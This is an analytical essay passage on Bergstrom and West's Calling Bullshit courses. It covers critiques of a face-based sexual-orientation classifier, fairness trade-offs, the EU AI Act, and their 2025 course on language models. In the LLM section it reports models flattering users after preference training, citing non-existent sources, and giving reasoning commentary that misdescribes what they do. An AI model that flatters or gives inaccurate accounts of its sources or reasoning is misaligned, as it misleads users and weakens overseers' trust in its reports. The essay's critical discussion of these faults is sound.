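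Bergstrom and West argue that even if the faces really do differ in shape, this would be weak evidence for the theory, because the study could hardly have disproved it. Had there been no difference, the theory's supporters could have blamed the photographs, or said that the hormones act on behaviour rather than on faces. Many other causes would also produce a difference, including genes, diet and exercise, and the way people treat someone with a certain kind of face.

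This is slightly too harsh, because the theory predicted a direction, and wider jaws on gay men would have counted against it. But a rival explanation predicts the same direction. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), point out that a camera held low makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. If straight men tend to take selfies from below and straight women from above, the outlines would differ in the way the hormone theory predicts.

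### Kosinski and Wang's answers

Kosinski sent comments on the first version of the case study, and Bergstrom and West thanked him in the revision of 19 September 2017. They described a productive email discussion and offered to post a response from the authors, but the case study does not include one.

In the *Author Note*, which answers critics in general, Kosinski and Wang write that they neither designed nor intended the study to explore the hormone theory, and that agreement with a theory does not prove it. This concedes most of what Bergstrom and West wanted, but it is hard to reconcile with the original paper. The paper claimed "strong support" for the theory and, as quoted by Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, also claimed to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation".

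In the note, Kosinski and Wang also argue that the classifier must be relying on faces, rather than something incidental, partly because its findings match the hormone theory. But in the paper, they had offered those findings as support for the theory. The classifier and the theory can support each other only if one of them has good independent evidence.

Their argument from the outline of the face is stronger, because the outline is hard to change by grooming. The outline alone gave a score of 75% for men and 63% for women, but the objection about camera angles still applies.

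### Later tests

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. A simple rule based only on whether each of two women wore eyeshadow could pick out the lesbian 63% of the time. Adding six questions, on topics such as hair length, lipstick and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70%. Wang and Kosinski's classifier scored 71% with one photograph per woman. The survey supports Bergstrom and West only indirectly, because it used self-reports rather than photographs. It shows that presentation carries enough information to explain the classifier's score for women, but not that the classifier used that information.

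Leuner tested 20,910 photographs from dating sites. The rebuilt network scored 68% for men and 77% for women. Leuner then shrank each picture to a grid of 25 coloured squares, too coarse to show eyes, nose or jaw, and a classifier still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. A classifier that used only the shapes of facial features scored about the same, at 62% and 72%.

Some of Leuner's other results favour Wang and Kosinski. Balancing the men for facial hair or glasses barely lowered the score, and the angle of the head was only weakly related to orientation, so none of these cues alone explains the result. But the outline of the face, which had been the best argument for a biological explanation, was among the least useful features in the new data.

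Leuner's data also have a problem similar to one in the criminality case. All the photographs of straight people came from one general dating site, while about 91% of the photographs of gay people that Leuner downloaded came from two other sites, which catered only to gay men or gay women. Leuner acknowledges that websites may compress pictures differently. The classifiers could have partly learned to tell the websites apart.

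A study by Dawei Wang, not the Wang of the original paper, avoids this by taking everyone from a single dating site. *Where Do We Come From?* (Wang, 2022) reports using about 15,000 people, half of them gay and half straight. Gay users were more likely to wear glasses in their pictures, and straight women were more likely to smile and turn their heads. In the journal version, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Wang covered each face until only a thin border of background remained. The border alone predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers giving the overall brightness of the red, green and blue in the picture.

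This is the best evidence so far for the mundane explanation, because hormones don't affect a strip of wallpaper. Kosinski and Wang list Leuner's and Dawei Wang's studies as successful replications, and both studies did predict orientation from dating photographs. But neither result supports the biological explanation. They don't rule it out either, because face shape might add some information beyond what is in the background.

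Standardised photographs would help to settle this. Kosinski, Yilun Wang and a colleague later used them in the study of political views mentioned earlier, *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023). They acknowledge there that self-selected pictures mix facial features with grooming, expression and image quality. For sexual orientation, the two sides also disagree about the evidence from human judges. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance with well-controlled photographs, while Kosinski and Wang cite laboratory studies in which people did as well as the human judges in their own study.

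A more serious doubt concerns the results that Bergstrom and West had agreed to accept. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis of the data that Wang and Kosinski had posted online. The critics shuffled the records, repeated the published selection procedure, and got scores below 57%. Gelman had not checked their work, and Wang and Kosinski had added a little random noise to the posted data to protect privacy. The two later studies still make it likely that dating photographs reveal orientation to some degree. But a critic who doesn't look inside the black box would not find a fault of this kind.

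### Harm without error

Kosinski and Wang make one argument that withstands these criticisms, which is that a classifier can expose gay people even if it identifies them by their glasses and lighting. Dawei Wang's results make the danger look worse, because blurring a picture or masking the face does not remove the information. According to Datta and colleagues, six members of the United Nations punish same-sex activity with death. A government could use such a classifier to find gay people whether or not the hormone theory is true.

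Debunking the explanation therefore does little for the people at risk, and the course covers the harm algorithms can do separately. "Algorithmic Ethics", the last of six segments in its 2017 lecture on big data, is about gender and racial bias in machine learning and in recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. It encourages students to "call bullshit on machine injustice", according to Calling Bullshit's *Course Lectures, Spring 2017* (2017). For further reading, Bergstrom and West suggest Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 book on the damage algorithms do when institutions use them to make decisions about people.

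Algorithmic bias, meaning systematic error or unfairness towards some groups, often begins in the training data. One cause is that the data include too few examples of some groups. For instance, according to Dawei Wang's dissertation, face recognition is less accurate for younger people because the training data contain fewer photographs of them. Adding more should improve accuracy for that group.

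Prejudiced labels are harder to fix. If a company trains a program on past hiring decisions in which its managers turned down good female applicants, the program will learn to turn them down too. Adding more of the same decisions would only teach it the managers' prejudice more exactly. Amazon abandoned a program for screening job applications because it was biased against women, as Dawei Wang also notes.

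The black box method works well on both problems. A critic can find missing groups by counting who is in the data and comparing error rates between groups. They can also check for prejudiced labels by asking who assigned them and on what grounds, as Bergstrom and West did with criminal convictions.

Researchers can sometimes detect bias in a model just by sending it requests and comparing the answers. Datta and colleagues, whose work on "criminal" faces came up earlier, ran the same test after asking image models to make faces look gay or straight. Classifiers could tell the two sets of pictures apart 83% to 88% of the time. When the models then wrote character sketches from the pictures, they more often gave the "gay" faces jobs in fashion and theatre. The same models nearly always refused to guess which of two people was more likely to be gay.

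They could send thousands of requests, though, whereas a rejected job applicant sees one decision and usually can't find out what happened to the other applicants. Only someone with access to the data or to a large number of results can use the method.

### Choosing a standard of fairness

Even full access would leave one question open. Suppose a court uses a program that flags defendants it predicts will commit another crime. In each of two groups, the program flags 80% of those who later reoffend, and 80% of its flags are correct.

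| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Future offenders | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Share of non-offenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

The flags seem fair in that they are equally reliable in both groups, but unfair in that a person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely as one in the other group to be flagged.

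The court could flag more people in group B until it wrongly flagged 20% of the non-offenders there as well, or 160 people. Even if the program then flagged all 200 future offenders, only 56% of its flags in group B would be correct, compared with 80% in group A.

Better programming can shrink these gaps by reducing mistakes. But as long as the base rates differ and some flags are wrong, no program can catch the same share of offenders in both groups, be equally reliable in both, and wrongly flag the same share of non-offenders in both at the same time. A student of the course could work out every number in the table without knowing how the program works. Deciding whether equal reliability matters more than an equal risk of being wrongly flagged is a moral and political choice. The base rates also need checking, because "future offenders" in real data usually means people the police arrested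 again.

### What European law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited two practices similar to those in the course's case studies, however accurate the system is.

One of the Act's prohibitions covers systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based *solely* on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Software that claimed to spot future criminals from their faces alone would very probably fall under it. A system that combines such a score with other evidence may not, because of the word "solely". The Act also exempts systems that support a human's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

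The other ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individual people by sexual orientation, sex life, race, political opinions, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. It does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

The Act as a whole also exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, so it would probably not have stopped Wang and Kosinski's study. The ban on sorting people covers only biometric data, so it does not apply to a program that infers sexual orientation from Facebook "likes", which Kosinski had warned about in 2013. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a classifier that used only the wallpaper behind a face.

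## Use in other schools, and the 2025 course on language models

The course's influence depends heavily on teachers elsewhere, because most people who read about the face studies will never take a class in Seattle. Bergstrom and West offer their materials for free and ask other instructors to credit them and tell them how the classes go. They also ask people not to copy the pages onto other websites, so that they can correct any mistakes in one place.

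### Who teaches it

In May 2017, Long listed universities that had contacted the pair about running a version of the course, including Stanford, Oxford and Nantes. Long named only two places already teaching one, a Catholic high school in Minnesota and a technical college in Copenhagen. The University of Alaska Anchorage was due to start that autumn. By October, some 60 colleges and universities had been in touch, according to the University of Washington Information School, which does not report how many went on to teach a version.

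The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, gave Bergstrom and West $50,000 to help bring the material to high school students, journalists and the public. They also built callingbull.org, a version of the site without the profanity, for schools that could not use the title. They warn that some of its links still lead to papers that use the word "bullshit" or stronger profanity.

Their book, *Calling Bullshit: The Art of Skepticism in a Data-Driven World*, came out in 2020. According to Joseph, it had sold about 100,000 copies and appeared in more than 20 languages by September 2023. On the *About Us* page of Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?, the website of their 2025 course, Bergstrom and West report over 100,000 copies sold in English alone and translations into eleven languages. Joseph's earlier but higher count of languages may include deals for editions that had not yet appeared.

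According to the same page, over 130 universities teach the course. This is the authors' own count, and they don't explain whether it includes universities that borrow a few lectures.

### What other teachers changed

Two teachers at the McGehee School in New Orleans, Carolyn Thompson Tapp (history and government) and Catherine Cresson (chemistry), spent the summer of 2017 watching all the lectures and made the material into a month-long unit for high school juniors. Cresson told the University of Washington Information School that after a few weeks the students were tracing information to its sources and considering whether to trust them. This habit is useful, but it differs from the black box method, which tests a claim regardless of who makes it. Checking the source would not have exposed the chart of musicians' deaths, because it came from a professor.

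Christina Serkowski, an English teacher at University Prep in Seattle, adapted parts of the curriculum for "An Intentional Media Diet", a class on how people use media and digital technology. The class also drew on a book about young people and apps.

Carrie Diaz Eaton built a full course at Bates College in Maine, "Calling Bull in a Digital World", for 24 students. Her biggest change was to teach some R, a programming language for analysing and plotting data. Bergstrom and West tell students that they can refute many claims without examining the technical methods behind them, but Diaz Eaton had her students use some of those methods. The class also wrote the criteria she would use to grade their graphics. For the final project, each student found three pieces of misleading information, analysed the data behind one in R, publicly refuted another, and improved an existing graphic for the third.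 One student tested how Google Translate chooses "he" or "she" when the original language does not specify, according to Bates College.

In a workshop for other teachers, Diaz Eaton's *Calling Bull* presented the course as a way to examine how information interacts with power, racism and justice. The materials, including a syllabus from winter 2019, are free to download. The page for Diaz Eaton's *Calling Bull in an Age of Big Data with R* shows 2,933 downloads, which could come from many teachers or from a few who downloaded every file.

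A philosophy course at Moravian University in Pennsylvania differed more from the original. It ran online in spring 2024 as "Topics in Ethics" and covered how critical thinking contributes to ethical living. According to Wiki Education's *Topics in Ethics C Calling Bullshit* (2024), 20 students also edited Wikipedia, making 80 edits to three articles and adding 13 references.

### Does it work, and what do critics say?

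No published study appears to have measured what students learn from Calling Bullshit or from a course modelled on it. The nearest evidence concerns a different course, "Science and Nonsense", which Dyer and Hall studied in 2019. *Digest No. 07* (2020), a research summary from the Council of Independent Colleges, describes the study as longitudinal, with control groups. Dyer and Hall surveyed 806 college students at the beginning and end of a semester about beliefs unsupported by reliable reasoning or credible data. These beliefs fell substantially among students in the critical thinking classes, which addressed pseudoscience directly and had three different instructors. They did not fall among students in research methods classes or unrelated general education classes.

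This is encouraging for Calling Bullshit because it suggests that teaching research methods is not enough and that students benefit from taking apart specific bad claims. But conspiracy theories were the beliefs least likely to change, and a drop in pseudoscientific belief doesn't show that students read charts better. A test of Calling Bullshit would need to include sound charts as well as misleading ones, because otherwise a student who had learned to reject every chart would get full marks.

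On their website, Bergstrom and West answer several objections to the course. Some critics call the profanity puerile. Bergstrom and West reply that the word has few exact synonyms and that philosophers use it, and they admit that they like its rhetorical force. The callingbull.org version weakens their point about synonyms, since "bull" seems to be an adequate substitute. Others object that the course leaves out *How to Lie with Statistics*, Darrell Huff's popular 1954 book. Bergstrom and West think the book served readers of the 1950s well, but that the casual racism and sexism of its illustrations make it almost unusable in a college class today.

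### A course about when not to use a chatbot

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bergstrom and West made it a focus of their university course. In February 2025 they put a separate free course online, *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?* (Bergstrom and West, 2025), about large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained on text to predict what comes next. They promise to explain how LLMs work, when LLMs save effort and when they are likely to mislead.

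The course has 18 lessons of five to ten minutes each. A teacher can build an hour's discussion around one lesson, or assign four or five per class and finish in two weeks. In *Modern day oracles or bullshit machines*, the abstract of a talk in Copenhagen, Bergstrom describes the audience as every first-year college student and high school student who wants to reflect on being human in a world full of LLMs. A Technical University of Denmark page lists the course among the university's teaching resources, but this doesn't mean the university teaches it.

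The guide for instructors, Bergstrom and West's *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, calls the 2025 course a humanities course and "perhaps most importantly a why-not-to course". In one exercise, students sort writing tasks by whether an LLM should do them. Bergstrom and West would happily let an LLM appeal a parking ticket, but would never let it write a child's fan letter. An email asking a professor about an internship falls in between. An LLM can help students who don't know the etiquette by showing them how such emails usually look, but the students have to supply their reasons for writing. In *Bullshit Machines for Bullshit Work*, Bergstrom and West complain of having to write progress reports that nobody will read, and they think LLMs suit pointless work of this kind.

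The 2025 course omits much of the 2017 material, and none of its 18 lessons is about causality, statistical traps or misleading axes. It keeps Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters, the assumption that students need no technical background, and Brandolini's principle. That principle applies even more strongly now, because an LLM can draft a convincing fake scientific paper in seconds. Drafting one used to take a month and real expertise, and refuting it still takes as long as it did then.

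### "Bullshit" or "hallucination"?

Computer scientists call it hallucination when an LLM makes something up. *The Nature of Bullshit*, by Bergstrom and West, gives two reasons to reject the term. A person who hallucinates has a false perception, and LLMs have no perceptions. Hallucination is also a sign that something has gone wrong, but an LLM that invents a fact is guessing and sounding confident, as its makers designed it to do. *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (Bergstrom and Ogbunu, 2023) had made a similar case.

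The lesson also rewords the 2017 definition of bullshit, which is now communication "intended to appear authoritative or persuasive" without regard to truth or logical consistency. The old wording required an attempt to impress and overwhelm, and a chatbot's tidy summary doesn't overwhelm readers. But the new wording still requires an intention, and Bergstrom and West say elsewhere in the course that LLMs have no desires, so the intention would have to belong to the companies that build them.

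Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* gives another version of the argument, which avoids this problem by relying on indifference alone. It argues that ChatGPT is a bullshit machine in Frankfurt's sense because it cannot care whether what it says is true. The same reasoning would apply to a pocket calculator, but nobody calls a calculator's answers bullshit, because its makers built it to get them right.

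*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, published on Springer Nature Communities, objects that Frankfurt's category is moral and does not suit a statistical model, which follows regularities in text rather than beliefs. Bergstrom and West are open to this objection because they complain that "hallucination" treats a machine like a person, and "bullshit" does so at least as much.

"Bullshit" is still a more useful word for readers in practice than "hallucination," because it implies that the same process produces true and false answers, in the same confident tone, and that readers can tell them apart only by checking. A reader who expects hallucinations may instead look for signs of a malfunction, such as garbled text, and trust an answer that has none.

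### A Turing test in the classroom

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether a judge, exchanging text messages with it and with a person, could tell which was which. Bergstrom and West explain how to run a version in class:

1. A colleague sits outside the room, connected to the instructor by a messaging program that the class can see on a screen.
2. The students suggest an opening message, and the instructor types it.
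3. In one conversation, the colleague pastes each message into ChatGPT and pastes its answer back. In the other, the colleague writes the answers.
4. The instructor reads each answer aloud and takes suggestions for the next message. Each conversation lasts about five minutes.
5. The students vote on which conversation was with the machine, then discuss what gave it away.

The colleague writes the human answers in a separate editor and pastes them in, so that the "user is typing" notice doesn't reveal which conversation is which. In the terms of the 2017 course, the notice is a confound. Reply speed may be another, since a person can take longer than ChatGPT to write a sentence.

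The instructions given to ChatGPT also make the test easier to pass. The guide's instructions, adapted from the researchers Jones and Bergen, tell ChatGPT to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, usually answers in fewer than five words and knows little about the world. Such short answers give the class little to judge. A class that guessed blindly would still be right half the time, so the discussion afterwards is more useful than the vote.

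### What the authors have taken back

Bergstrom and West list every substantive correction in the *Changelog* of Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?, partly to illustrate their own fallibility. The first came on 13 February 2025, within days of the launch. They had written that LLMs "don't engage in logical reasoning". Readers pointed to chain-of-thought models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and Bergstrom and West changed the sentence to say that LLMs don't reason the way people do. They could have tried to define logical reasoning in a way that excluded these models, but decided they were not eager to defend that position.

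In April 2025 the authors added a long section on OpenAI's o3 model, which had identified a street corner in Seattle from a photograph stripped of its location data. They found this "pretty amazing" but also frightening, because an authoritarian government could use it to find where innocent-looking pictures were taken. The instructor guide describes a round of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street photograph was taken. The authors came within five miles of the right spot in Athens, and o3 came within two.

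That September they conceded, because of Jones and Bergen's experiments, that LLMs had passed the Turing test, at least in five-minute conversations with non-expert judges. The lesson used to say that LLMs "may beat" Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, to passing the test, and now says that they "got there first".

In April 2026, Bergstrom and West added an explanation of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give the answers they prefer. They acknowledge that a pure text predictor could not simulate conversation as well as a model trained this way. They also blame this training for models' flattery, since people like hearing that they have asked a great question.

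In a March 2025 entry, the authors cited a study in which commercial LLMs gave incorrect or non-existent sources 37% to 94% of the time, depending on the product. In July they added that the running commentary some models give on their own thinking does not accurately describe what the model is doing, and called the commentary a classic example of bullshit.

Few courses publish their mistakes like this, and doing so follows the 2017 rule that critics must admit fault. But Bergstrom and West did not apply the first correction throughout the lessons. The closing principle of *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, the lesson they corrected, is still that students should not think LLMs are capable of logical reasoning. *Turing Tests and Bullshit Benchmarks* still says that LLMs lack "the capacity to think through problems logically". A student who reads only the lessons would not learn that Bergstrom and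 West had given up this claim.

The 2017 course advised critics to evaluate claims without examining the technical "black box" behind them. In the LLM course, Bergstrom and West often do look inside, and infer what a model can't do from the fact that it predicts words. Yet they explain in *Hard to understand, harder to fix* that nobody planned how a model's trillion or so learned parameters interact, which makes it difficult to understand how the model works. If so, we can infer little about the limits of what a model can do from knowing that it predicts words.

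### Proofs, and the sense of truth

Bergstrom and West's *The First-Step Fallacy* mocks optimists who say that LLMs "can't do math yet, but they will only get better". The optimists were right about mathematics. In July 2025, five months after the course appeared, the company Harmonic announced that its AI system Aristotle had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This was enough for a gold medal, and the solutions were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

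The lesson's title names a real fallacy, since rapid progress in the past doesn't guarantee more, but that doesn't show that progress will stop. The lesson also gives specific reasons to expect trouble soon, including model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Any harm from model collapse did not prevent Aristotle's result.

Aristotle's result also weakens an argument in Bergstrom and West's *No, They Aren't Doing That*. Researchers often give LLMs tests designed for people, such as stories that probe a child's moral reasoning. Bergstrom and West argue that a good score is only indirect evidence of the ability, and that the test or one like it may have been in the training data. This is a fair warning about tests of morality. But the Olympiad sets new problems each year, so Aristotle is unlikely to have copied its solutions from the training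 data. A checked proof is also direct evidence of mathematical ability, because producing one is what mathematicians are trying to do.

The claim that LLMs lack any "fundamental sense of truth and falsehood" is harder to settle. The best defence of it is that Lean, not the model, established that Aristotle's proofs were correct. A system that is indifferent to truth can still produce truths if something else filters out its errors. Bergstrom and West describe a similar case in *The AI Scientist*. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used a model to generate new protein structures, then made the proteins to check whether the model was right, a step Bergstrom and West call critical.

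The best reply is that a checker can't make up for bad guesses. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and each step has ten plausible moves, only one of which leads to the theorem. Random choices would find the proof once in 10^100 attempts. Lean can reject invalid moves, but it doesn't show which valid ones are worth making. A model that finds the proof must therefore be very good at favouring moves that work, and in mathematics that takes some sensitivity to what is true.

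Whether this counts as a sense of truth depends partly on how strictly we define the phrase. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that people ordinarily credit LLMs with knowledge and beliefs, and that this gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think LLMs have them, provided we understand these states in an undemanding way. It recommends more caution about consciousness. On this view, Bergstrom and West could be right to doubt that LLMs have experiences but wrong to deny that they can know anything.

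The lesson on science dismisses The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that writes whole research papers, as "merely hype". That looks too strong now. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described the system in *Nature*, and one of the system's manuscripts passed peer review at a 2025 conference workshop, according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). Workshops tend to have lower standards than the main conference, as the blogger nightingal3 (2025) pointed out when asking how a flawed paper had passed review at one.

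But Bergstrom and West also argue that automating science would be misguided even if machines wrote rigorous papers, because the value of science lies in the human understanding it creates. A flawless proof would not have that value until someone studied it. The obvious reply is that people can study the proof, which they couldn't do if the machine hadn't written it.

Most of what chatbots tell people can't be checked by a program the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Science at LLM Speed*, reports that the organisers of a leading machine learning conference found references to non-existent publications in papers submitted for 2026. Anyone could have caught these by looking them up, but the researchers who submitted the papers evidently had not.
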